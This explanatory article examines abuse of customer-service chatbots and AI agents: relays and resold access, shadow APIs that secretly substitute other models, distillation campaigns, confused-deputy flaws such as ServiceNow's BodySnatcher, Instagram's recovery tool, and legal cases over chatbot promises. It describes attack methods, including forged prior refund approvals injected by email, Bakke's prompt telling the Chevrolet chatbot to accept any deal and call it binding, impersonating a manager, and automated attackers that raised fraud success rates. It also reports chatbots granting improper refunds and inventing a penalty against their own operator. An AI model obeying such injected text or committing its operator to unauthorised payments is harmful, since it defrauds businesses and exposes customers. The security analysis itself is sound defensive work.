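A relay is a service that passes its customers' requests to someone else's model, usually at a discount. Relays can get access to the model through free chat, trial accounts, promotional credits or stolen API keys. In China, where Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models, relays are called transfer stations. According to Okta, which sells login software, Chinese-language relays appear to be more numerous and much larger than English-language ones.

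Matt Lenhard came across this market while working on an AI gateway, a service that routes requests to different models. Abusers first opened accounts in bulk to collect free credit, then turned to the company's support chatbot. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. (Lenhard calls this 13 cents of usage for each dollar spent, but 0.13 is the price in yuan of a dollar's credit.) The ten cheapest relays on Lenhard's list had median discounts of 94% to 98%, which no reseller paying the official price could offer for long.

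The largest documented losses come from stolen keys. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which a relay used exposed credentials within minutes and ran up nearly a million dollars in charges before anyone noticed. A paid developer account may have no spending limit, and its owner may not see the bill until the end of the month. The maximum loss from free chat access is lower because the service can cap each visitor's use and often runs a cheap model, so million-dollar losses from stolen keys are poor evidence of what an open chat window will cost.

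Customers of a relay also take a risk, because they can't see which model answers them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined what they call shadow APIs, services that sell indirect access to well-known models without disclosing where they get it. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of them, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

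The researchers tested three of the services in depth, with eight models on each. They sent each model a set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models, a technique called fingerprinting. Eleven of the 24 combinations of service and model matched a different model from the one on sale. One service charged the full official price for GPT-5, but its answers looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download. In some other mismatches, customers would apparently have received a larger model than they paid for, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. The method was right 96% of the time on test services whose models the researchers had chosen themselves.

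Even a matching fingerprint didn't guarantee quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API but about 37% through each of the three services, although its fingerprint matched every time. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the services cut the model's thinking time to save money. Higher prices didn't predict better answers either. Because the services hide their sources, it isn't clear from the study how many relied on free chat, but buyers of repackaged chat access would find it just as hard to check what they were getting.

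### Running up the bill

Someone who only wants to harm an operator doesn't need an adapter, because they can ignore the chatbot's replies. If a small shop has prepaid $20 for its chatbot and each request costs half a cent, 4,000 messages would use up the money. That would take about three minutes at the peak rate in the April incident, or less than a day with a script that sent one message every 20 seconds. Messages that prompt long answers would use up the money sooner.

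A spending cap limits the operator's bill, but the chatbot stops working for every customer once the money is gone, as happened at 13 of the sites that Kaya and colleagues checked. Without a cap, the chatbot keeps working and the operator pays for the attacker's usage. Unit 42 recommends a cap together with an alert when usage departs sharply from normal, which at least gives the operator time to act. Limiting each visitor's usage also helps, though less so when the attacker can use many addresses.

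It can be hard to tell this attack from freeloading. Vercel presents the April traffic as an attempt to obtain inference but doesn't describe the content of the prompts, and a flood of requests costs the same whatever the sender wants. The sender's aim may become clearer when the operator stops answering. At Nous the scripts stopped after two hours without replies, which fits callers who wanted the output. An attacker who wanted the chatbot out of service would have succeeded once it stopped answering.

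### Questions asked to train another model

The answers themselves can be valuable in bulk. In distillation, developers train a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it can produce similar answers at lower cost. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but it becomes contentious when a competitor collects the outputs without permission. The scripts at Nous that requested generated data may have been a small-scale example.

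Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June the company made a similar accusation about operators linked to Alibaba, this time over 28 million responses, as reported by Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September the figure for Alibaba had risen above 151 million. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) names seven companies in all and gives totals for five:

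| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The periods differ, so the totals don't rank the companies by intensity. DeepSeek's daily average was more than three times Moonshot's.

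At its peak, the Alibaba campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is around 850 a day for each account, or one every 100 seconds. A programmer with a busy coding agent could make as many, so a per-account limit strict enough to catch the campaign would also annoy paying customers. A single prompt from such a campaign can also look ordinary. Anthropic looks instead for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of variations on one prompt.

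Relays supply this trade with accounts, and some also save their customers' conversations and sell them. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such transcripts, and MiniMax set up a relay through a shell company to collect them. A programmer who uses a relay to save money may therefore be providing training data, along with any confidential code in the prompts.

Anthropic has responded by requiring some users to verify their identity and by showing a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full text. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and favours the export controls that the campaigns are said to undermine, so it has an interest in how people read these numbers. US agencies have since accused six Chinese companies of distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), which adds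 that the disclosures don't show how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI.

Little of this applies directly to a shop's chatbot. The campaigns targeted Claude's strongest models, largely through fraudulent accounts and API access. A support chatbot runs on a cheaper model with instructions to talk about deliveries, and its answers would make poor training material. Companies that offer a capable general model for free, as Nous did, are more exposed.

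### Theft, breach of contract or free samples

Vercel calls the unauthorised use of paid inference "inference theft". Some people online suggested that Chipotlai Max violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the 1986 US law against unauthorised access to computers, but lawyers who spoke to Gizmodo thought this highly unlikely because Pepper was free and open to the public. Joseph DeMarco, a cybercrime attorney, compared it to taking too many free cheese samples at Costco, and pointed out that nobody had guessed a password or done anything else associated with criminal hacking.

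The comparison fits a person who asks Pepper for some Python better than it fits a relay, which is more like someone who carries the tray outside and sells the cheese. DeMarco's reasoning also depends on there being no barrier. Once an operator has blocked an adapter, a developer who gets around the block can no longer say that the service was open to everyone.

Breach of contract is the more promising claim. Chipotle's terms forbid users to "alter or modify" its services except as reasonably necessary for their intended purpose. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor at Baruch College, told Gizmodo that connecting the chatbot to a coding tool serves no customer-support purpose. Chipotle might still have to argue that an adapter that only sends messages alters its services.

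Lev-Aritz also thought that damages would be hard to quantify, since the service is free to the public and the project hardly affected Chipotle's costs. That may be true of a joke that lasted a few days, but an operator that pays for each run of the model has records of the number of requests and the price of each, so it could calculate the cost of a long-running relay fairly precisely.

Lev-Aritz saw the more serious risk in the project's page, which explained how to build adapters for other companies' chatbots and asked for contributions. That invitation could help establish intent in a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and it gave more companies a reason to sue. Dezendorf, who made Chipotlai Max, told Gizmodo that it was "definitely not legal", a firmer view than the lawyers took.

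How a caller gets access affects the legal position more than the adapter does. Opening accounts under false names or with stolen cards involves deception, whatever the accounts are for, and using a stolen API key is much closer to the password-guessing that DeMarco found no sign of at Chipotle. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, calls the resale of American models to China illegal and argues that Washington already has the tools to pursue the sellers. None of this applies to a program that asks a question in a public chat window without logging in.

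Such a program may still break the terms of service. Hou and colleagues found terms for 62 of the 64 services they studied, and 58 of those explicitly prohibited at least one of five practices that adapters rely on. The table also includes restrictions that apply only in some circumstances, such as a ban on commercial resale.

| Practice | Services that restrict it, out of 62 |
|---|---|
| Automated access | 57 |
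| Providing the service to others | 50 |
| Getting round usage limits | 49 |
| Sharing an account | 48 |
| Using several accounts or claiming a free offer repeatedly | 35 |

Where the terms did not cover a practice, the researchers recorded only the omission and did not treat it as permission. Terms can also differ between editions of the same product. Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy forbids redistribution outright in its international terms but only under certain conditions in its Chinese personal edition.

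These services restrict automated access more often than any other practice, and it is the one an honest agent can't avoid. An agent that asks a company's chatbot one question about its user's refund resells nothing, shares no account and costs the operator about as much as the user would have. It still breaches terms that ban all automated access, as does a relay that sells a million answers.

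## Whose permissions the chatbot uses

An agent asking about its user's refund has to tell the chatbot whose order it means. It might write that it is contacting the shop for Ana Silva about order 4471, and that the money should go to a new card. A chatbot could accept that message as sufficient, even though it doesn't establish which software is connecting, which person the software represents, or what that person may do.

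An API can use a key to identify the software, a login to identify the person, and a record of that person's permissions to check what they may do. A public chat window may identify the person only by a name and an order number, and anyone who has seen the parcel label could supply both.

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what the caller may do. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, warn that authenticating a caller doesn't settle what it is authorised to do. An agent can hold a valid login for its user and still lack that user's authority for a particular request. For example, someone who asks an agent to find out when a parcel will arrive hasn't authorised it to change the delivery address.

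### The confused deputy

Even when a chatbot correctly identifies its caller, it may do something the caller has no right to do, because it has wider permissions than the caller. The security term for this is "confused deputy", from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns programmers' code into something a computer can run. Tymshare let the compiler write files in a system directory so that it could record statistics about its use there. Users could also name a file where the compiler would put debugging information. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

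The compiler had permissions from two sources, its user and Tymshare, and couldn't specify which to use for each file. Hardy blamed this rather than the compiler's code, which had been correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it. Forbidding the name of the billing file would have protected only that file. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between the two sets of permissions, but soon had programs that needed more than two sets.

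Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and permit its use. Under that system, a user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the output file. The user can't give the compiler a capability for the billing file without already having permission to write to that file.

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them. A chatbot with tools can easily become one, because it needs access to every customer's orders in order to answer questions about any of them. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) puts the condition in symbols. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. The agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a user and

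(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

In the paper's example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee has logged in honestly, and the agent has access. If it runs the query with its own permissions, the employee sees the salaries.

The compiler followed fixed rules about which file to open, but a chatbot's model chooses which tool to call and what details to fill in based on the text it is given, which may include an injected instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". Developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with a model they can only lower the risk and limit the damage.

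### The ServiceNow flaw

Large companies use ServiceNow's software to handle internal requests, such as an employee's order for a laptop. In October 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found that an outsider could use ServiceNow's chatbot system to become an administrator. He named the flaw BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420).

ServiceNow's chatbot engine, Virtual Agent, originally followed fixed dialogue flows. It identified what an employee wanted and started a routine that developers had written for it, such as resetting a password or filing a support ticket. ServiceNow also provided an interface that let employees reach Virtual Agent from other chat platforms, such as Slack or Microsoft Teams. Each connection used a secret, which served as the software's password. The system then matched the person in the chat to a ServiceNow account, a process called account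 linking.

The company later extended this interface so that outside AI agents could talk to agents on its platform. The new connections came with the same secret for every customer, so anyone who learned it could connect to any company where the connections were active. Account linking required only an email address, with no password or second proof of identity. The platform therefore treated a caller who gave an administrator's address as that administrator for the rest of the conversation.

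AppOmni considered the risk from these two faults alone "relatively minimal". The system sent its replies to a preset address, where the impostor couldn't read them. The worst use Costello found was to send a message to human support staff in a trusted colleague's name.

The danger came from the agents. Costello found an internal routine that could start any active agent the linked account had permission to use, even one the company had never made available in a chat. ServiceNow had also given every customer a default agent that could create records in any table of the database. In the demonstration, Costello posed as an administrator and told this agent to create a new account and give it administrator rights.

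The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but it asked in the conversation the impostor was conducting, and the impostor could send an approval without seeing the request.

| Part of the system | Question it bears on | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dialogue flows | What may the person do? | Nothing; they limited what an impostor could reach |
| Interface for other chat platforms | Which software, and which person? | Nothing in itself, but its safety depended on the settings of each connection |
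| One secret for all customers | Which software is connecting? | Anyone with the secret looked like an approved connection |
| Linking by email address alone | Which person does it speak for? | Anyone who knew the address could pass as its owner |
| Powerful default agent | What may the person do? | A chat caller could use it to change any table, even where the company had not offered it in chat |
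| Confirmation in the chat | Which person does it speak for? | The impostor could approve the impostor's own request |

The default agent's failure is less clear-cut than the others. Administrators are allowed to create accounts, so once ServiceNow had accepted the impostor as an administrator, it correctly applied an administrator's permissions. By the formal definition, the agent wasn't a confused deputy, because the administrator being impersonated did have access. Still, few companies need to create administrators through a chat channel. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the official record of the flaw, classes it as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges" and rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10.

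AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October by changing the secret and removing the default agent. Customers that ran the software on their own machines had to install an update. When the flaw became public in January 2026, ServiceNow said it knew of no attacks on customers (Willing, 2026, *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow's API and Agents*). On 14 January, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also entered "none" for exploitation in the official record.

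That is less reassuring than it might seem. Costello told TechInformed that ServiceNow's conversation logs don't show whether an impostor started a conversation. An investigator would need other evidence, such as an unfamiliar internet address in another log.

### Instagram's recovery assistant

Attackers did exploit a similar gap at Instagram. Meta, which owns Instagram, ran an AI support tool for people locked out of their accounts. A user could ask it for a password reset link, and the system did not check that the email address they gave matched the one on the account. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) describes a video posted by the attackers in which someone asks the assistant to link an account to a new email address, and the assistant sends a code to that address.

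The attacks began around 17 April 2026, and Meta discovered them about six weeks later, on 31 May. The company notified at least 20,225 people, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. Fewer accounts may have been stolen, because Meta's count could include people who had reset their own passwords, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse*. Accounts that required a second proof of identity at login were safe.

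Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, states that the tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in "a separate code path". This account is convenient for a company that promotes AI, but it is plausible. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, compared the attack to talking a support employee into breaking the rules. If Meta's account is right, the attack required no persuasion, because no part of the system compared the two addresses. A web form with the same bug would have sent the same links. Meta planned to repair the address check before bringing the tool back.

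An experienced support employee might still have wondered why someone wanted the link sent to an unfamiliar address. The model did not provide that informal safeguard, and a company that replaces employees with a chatbot may not know how often it relied on their suspicion.

### Messages in someone else's name

Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of Intigriti, which runs reward programmes for people who report security flaws, tested customer-service chatbots at several companies. The findings earned more than $50,000 in rewards over a few weekends. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes the findings, which De Ceukelaire had already presented at the hacking conference DEF CON.

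Many chatbots offer to email a transcript of the conversation. If the chatbot doesn't check that the address belongs to the caller, the caller can make the company send text they chose to someone else. The message comes from the company's real address, so the recipient has good reason to trust it. One chatbot also accepted messages by email and treated the displayed sender address as genuine, though anyone can forge it. De Ceukelaire wrote to it in a victim's name, and the company sent the victim a phishing email from its own support address.

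Forged sender addresses caused more harm when the chatbot had tools. Some chatbots looked up the supposed sender's account and wrote a reply containing private data. If the forged email copied in another address, the chatbot might send the reply there too. Checking the sender didn't always help, because one part of the system could verify one address in the message while another part used a different address to find the account. This could happen even when each part followed its own rules.

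Telephone systems had similar problems. Some accepted the caller's number as proof of identity, although callers can fake it. Others asked questions, and De Ceukelaire took over one account by guessing the last four digits of a Social Security number. There are only 10,000 possibilities, so a program could try them all by phone unless the system counts failed attempts across calls. A chatbot that locks a caller out after three wrong codes also gives little protection if the phone line restarts the count with every call.

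Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe successes and don't report how many chatbots resisted, so their findings show which faults exist but not how common they are.

Most of these faults are older than language models. In an October 2025 attack that involved no language model, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) received thousands of unwanted emails within a few hours, apparently from companies such as Discord and The Washington Post. These companies had set up their Zendesk help-desk software to let anyone file a request under any email address. The software then sent an automatic acknowledgement to that address, with a subject line the abuser had written.

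An earlier Zendesk flaw also combined a forged sender with a copied-in address. Daniel, then a 15-year-old bug hunter, found that it gave a stranger access to the whole history of someone else's support ticket. Zendesk initially rejected his report because its reward programme excluded forged email, and did not confirm a fix until July 2024. NIST's *CVE-2024-49193* (2024) lists the flaw as "Authentication Bypass by Spoofing". Individual companies paid Daniel over $50,000, about what De Ceukelaire later earned from the chatbots.

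### What the language model contributed

The attackers got in mostly through ordinary authentication mistakes: a shared password, an email address accepted as proof of identity and a missing comparison between two addresses. Willing notes that BodySnatcher needed no clever prompt injection. By Meta's account, the Instagram attacks didn't either. Serious damage didn't require a language model, since Daniel used the Zendesk flaw to enter companies' private Slack workspaces.

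The model made more difference to what an impostor could do after getting in. Virtual Agent's fixed flows offered a short list of routines, while the default agent accepted a goal in ordinary English and worked out the steps to achieve it. Costello told TechInformed that an attacker can do more at a company that has built more agents for powerful or sensitive actions.

The agent could also carry information from one step to the next. Giving the new account administrator rights required its internal identifier, but the system sent its replies somewhere the attacker couldn't read them. The agent already had the identifier because it had just created the account, so the attacker didn't need to see it. A conventional interface that performed one operation per request would have stopped the attacker, or at least forced them to find another flaw.

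However, Costello, not the model, worked out which records to create and told the agent to create them. An ordinary program with permission to write to any table would have been just as dangerous. But developers can give an agent one very general tool and expect the model to use it sensibly, whereas a fixed dialogue flow needs only the narrow operations its developers wrote into it.

One of De Ceukelaire's findings did depend on the model. Someone can write an email that includes a made-up earlier exchange in which the company approved a refund. In Ayoub and De Ceukelaire's example, the chatbot accepts the forged approval and pays out $4,200. This attack is a form of prompt injection. It works because the chatbot treats the email's claim of approval as a real approval, whereas a conventional refund program checks the company's records and ignores what the email contains.

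### Checking permission inside the tool

Suppose a shop's order-lookup tool takes an email address and an order number, and the model fills in both. A caller who gets the model to enter someone else's details will see that person's order. The remedy is to check the caller's permission in the tool, or in ordinary software in front of it, where the model can't change the result.

The shop can redesign the tool so that the model supplies only the order number. The surrounding software takes the customer's identity from the logged-in session, and the database returns the order only if it belongs to that customer. The model then cannot retrieve another customer's order, whatever the caller writes. This resembles Hardy's solution because the permission comes from the caller, not the chatbot.

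Common software for building agents doesn't do this automatically. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether a particular call is permitted with the values the model has filled in. They may check that an account number has the right format, but that check would also accept an attacker's account number.

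The gap matters more with cheap models, which operators tend to choose for busy chatbots. Mellafe Zuvic reports tests in which injected text presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the agent's task. On average, 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials, compared with 19% for 15 leading models. GPT-4o mini attempted it every time. The tests counted attempts in a sandbox, so the rates indicate how often an operator would depend on the next safeguard.

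Mellafe Zuvic built such a safeguard, ScopeGate, which checks each call before it runs. It refuses calls that use tools the operator hasn't listed or values the operator hasn't approved, such as an unknown payout account. It also limits the size of payments and requires a unique key for certain actions, so that repeating a call doesn't send a payment twice. If anything is missing or an error occurs, it refuses the call. The model can't write to the operator's lists, so an injected instruction that changes the request can't change the rules ScopeGate checks it against.

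In one test, LangChain's default software carried out a change to an attacker's payout account, while ScopeGate refused the same call. ScopeGate also refused 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and 29 more from a model that received the reason for each refusal and tried again. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in the trial. The tests were small and were run by the person who built the tool. They also caught a programming error in an early version, which allowed a payment whose amount was not a number because such a value never counts as above the limit.

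Surapani and colleagues argue for a check at every call because, between a user's request and the action, the agent may have read a web page, revised its plan or passed part of the job to another agent. A broad permission granted at the start doesn't account for any of this. They also point out that checking calls one at a time leaves open the problem of limiting their combined effect. For example, a refund tool limited to $50 per call can still pay out $5,000 in a hundred calls.

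A permission check also depends on knowing who the caller is. It would have protected the salary database, and at Instagram a tool that compared the two addresses would not have sent the link. But it would not have stopped BodySnatcher by itself, because the attacker appeared to be an administrator, and administrators may create accounts. ServiceNow needed a second proof of identity during account linking, which AppOmni believes would have stopped the attack at that point. Signed credentials for agents could help establish which software is connecting, but a genuine agent may still speak for the wrong person. A permission check also cannot show whether a correctly identified customer is lying to get a refund.

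An operator who is unsure of the caller's identity can limit the damage by reducing the chatbot's permissions. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. A chatbot that reads an email from an unverified sender could then explain the returns policy, which anyone is allowed to know, but couldn't open an account or move money.

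Applied strictly, the rule would shut out some of the people who most need help. Someone who has lost access to both an account and its registered email address can't pass a check that sends a code to that address. The operator could pass such cases to an employee, but the employee needs to see what the model saw. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found that an email can show a person one text while the model reads another, so an employee who glances at the email and approves the chatbot's proposed action may be approving something that doesn't match the text they saw. It is safer for the employee to verify the request against the account's records.

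## Refunds, promises and bargaining between programs

A customer who has proved their identity can still ask for money they aren't owed, and a chatbot can agree to pay it. A commitment is anything a chatbot writes or does that binds its operator. If the chatbot calls a refund tool, the money leaves at once and the operator has to ask for it back. If the chatbot only tells the customer that a refund is available, the operator can refuse to pay, and a court may have to decide whether the operator owes the money.

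### A bereavement fare and a one-dollar car

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. While looking for flights from Vancouver, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to pay.

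In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling from British Columbia, the airline lost and had to pay C$812.02. Damages made up C$650.88 of this, and the rest was interest and fees. (Two slips in the tribunal's arithmetic, of $10 each, left Moffatt $20 short.)

The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation, not breach of contract. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its representatives said, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Rivers also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

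The Air Canada ruling carries limited weight as precedent because, as Business Law Today points out, it isn't a court decision. The tribunal also didn't decide whether a clear disclaimer would have protected the airline, because Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff but never filed a copy of them.

In 2023 visitors to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, got its ChatGPT-based chatbot to agree to absurd deals. One of them, Chris Bakke, told it to accept whatever the customer said and to describe every answer as legally binding. He then asked for a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for at most one dollar. The chatbot replied that this was a deal, with "no takesies backsies", according to the AI Incident Database. DailyAI's *Chevy dealer's chatbot tricked into selling car for $1* reports that the dealership honoured none of the chatbot's offers. Business Insider's *A car dealership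 added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) states that the one-dollar deal was not legally binding, though nobody appears to have tested this in court.

Moffatt spent money because he believed the chatbot's answer, whereas Bakke told the chatbot what to say and lost nothing when the dealer ignored it. In contract cases, courts generally consider what a reasonable person in the customer's position would have understood, and no reasonable person would think a dealer meant to sell a new Tahoe for a dollar.

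Another visitor, Colin Fraser, got the price of a used Chevrolet Trax down from $18,633 to $17,300. This deal is harder to dismiss because a dealer might well give a discount of about 7%. But according to The Decoder, Fraser got it by posing as a manager at the dealership and telling the chatbot what to offer. A screenshot of the chatbot's last message would have looked like an ordinary bargain. Moffatt's main evidence was also a screenshot, so an operator that wants to contest a screenshot needs a record of the whole conversation.

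In a recent Canadian case, a chatbot made a mistaken offer without anyone tricking it. Zach Giacomelli wanted to sell a 2021 BMW X3 back to BMW Toronto and texted with "Quinn", not knowing that Quinn was a chatbot. It offered C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on the car. A salesperson then phoned to withdraw the offer and said the dealership would pay C$20,000 at most. After a miscommunication by an employee, the chatbot had mistaken the amount Giacomelli owed for the dealership's price. Edelstein (2026) reports in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* that the dealership reinstated the offer after CBC News got in touch.

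Giacomelli hadn't accepted the offer and had asked for slightly more. A lawyer consulted by CBC still thought it reasonable to believe the two sides had a deal, because the chatbot had arranged a meeting to "lock it in". The case shows that bad publicity can make a company honour such an offer, but the legal question remains open because the case never reached a judge.

### Contracts that no person has read

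Programs can already make contracts under US law. Most states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, though New York has its own statute, according to the law firm Proskauer. Under Massachusetts's version of the relevant rule, published by the General Court as *Section 14*, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if nobody reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. California, where the Chevrolet dealership is, has the same rule, according to FindLaw. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes in *From Chatbot to Checkout* that the rule probably covers AI agents that buy things for their users, including when the seller uses one too.

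Under the rule, a contract can't be challenged merely because no human was involved, but not every exchange between programs is a contract. The version published by the Maine Legislature adds that ordinary law determines a contract's terms. The Tahoe offer would be no more binding if a software agent had asked for it on Bakke's behalf.

A Chinese court ruled for the operator. In June 2025 a user named Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and the chatbot invented a campus. When Liang objected, it promised to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan, according to City News Service. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026. Sixth Tone reports that neither side appealed, and the law firm Gowling WLG describes the judgment as final.

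The court reasoned that an AI system is not a legal person, so it can't express an intention of its own or act as the company's representative. The Canadian tribunal also didn't regard the chatbot as a separate entity, but concluded that its words were the airline's own. The facts help explain the difference. Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's fares, as it was meant to. Liang's was a general chatbot that made up a penalty against its own developer, which few users would take for company policy.

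Kern (2026) argues that cross-border sales need more uniform rules, because the older United Nations texts on electronic commerce don't deal with AI systems that act autonomously.

A customer who uses an agent may also find it harder to hold a company to its chatbot's mistake. Rivers did not expect Moffatt to compare two pages, but an agent can read the linked page in the time it takes to ask the question. If the agent has read both the page and the chatbot's answer, the customer will struggle to argue that the contradiction went unnoticed. A customer whose agent asked the same question 50 times and kept the one favourable answer would have an even weaker case.

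### A customer that can keep asking

Getting the screenshots from the Chevrolet site took persistence. Aharon Horwitz, who runs Fullpath, the company that supplied the chatbot, told Business Insider that its logs showed far more failed attempts than successful ones and that users "were at it for hours". An agent could keep trying for as long as its user was willing to pay to run it. Wilson reports that customers' agents are already reaching contact centres, and expects them eventually to request payment adjustments from banks.

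Suppose a chatbot grants an improper refund in a fraction p of conversations. If each conversation is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each try has a 1% chance of success, 100 tries have a 63% chance of at least one success. Raising that chance to 99% takes 459 tries, which is ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 (458.2) rounded up.

| Chance of success per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 459 tries |
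|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 36.8% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.0% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

If 1% of attempts to get a refund from a chatbot succeed, the first success takes 100 tries on average. A person who spent five minutes on each try would need more than eight hours, which is a lot of work for a $50 refund. A program can run the conversations at the same time while its user does something else.

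The formula fails if the 1% is an average over orders with different success rates. For example, the chatbot might give way in 10% of conversations about one order in ten, perhaps because those records are ambiguous, and never give way on the rest. A single try on a random order would still succeed 1% of the time. But the chance of at least one success in 100 tries on that order would be only about 10%, because no number of tries would work on the other nine orders in ten.

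Earlier attempts may also affect later ones. A caller that learns from each refusal will improve its chances, but they may fall if the chatbot has a record of those refusals. The operator may also notice the attempts. Horwitz learned of the Chevrolet episode from an automatic alert about unusual traffic, and Fullpath shut down the chatbot on that dealer's site soon afterwards.

The operator can limit the number of tries per order. If the limit is three and each try has a 1% chance of producing an improper refund, the overall chance falls to about 3%. The expected loss on a $50 order is then about $1.50, whereas with unlimited tries it approaches $50.

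The limit on tries needs to be per order. A caller can get around a limit per conversation by opening a new chat, and a limit per account by opening another account if the shop lets several accounts discuss the same order. Even with a limit per order, someone with 100 orders gets 300 tries and has a 95% chance of at least one improper refund. But the expected number is only three, so the shop would lose about $150 on $5,000 of sales.

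Making the first refusal final would reduce the loss further, but more honest customers would be denied refunds. If the chatbot wrongly refuses 5% of valid claims, one honest customer in 20 would lose their money. With three independent tries, only about one in 8,000 would. A second request could instead go to an employee, who would need to see the first. Wilson recommends that employees who take over from an automated process know what the agent has already asked for and which actions are complete.

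### Refunds in the DecodingTrust tests

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tested whether customer-service systems would break their shops' rules. They built a simulated shop in which the model could look up customers, issue refunds, grant store credit and send emails without a person's approval. Real companies usually involve a person in larger actions, but the researchers gave the model full autonomy to measure the worst plausible case.

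The tests used harmful goals in six categories: financial fraud, disclosing personal data, stating false company policies, acting on another customer's account, sending abusive messages, and destructive bulk actions such as cancelling other people's orders. An attempt counted as a success only if it fully achieved the harmful goal, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeeded.

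When the researchers simply stated the harmful goal, the attack success rate was 0% for every model in five of the six categories. The exception was financial fraud, which covers refunds, returns and credits that break the shop's rules. GPT-5.4 complied with 25.0% of those requests, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro with 10.0%, and the Claude models with none.

The researchers then used an automated attacker to rewrite the requests and, in some tests, to plant supporting text in the shop's records or tool descriptions. It developed each attack against an older model, GPT-5.1, in up to ten rounds. The table shows the results for direct attacks, in which the customer is the attacker. OpenClaw, Claude Code and the two development kits are the software that connects each model to its tools.

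| Model and surrounding software | Fraud, plain request | Fraud, optimised attack | All six categories, optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 25.0% | 95.0% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI Agents SDK | 10.0% | 95.0% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenClaw | 10.0% | 95.0% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google ADK | 10.0% | 75.0% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 0.0% | 50.0% | 27.6% |
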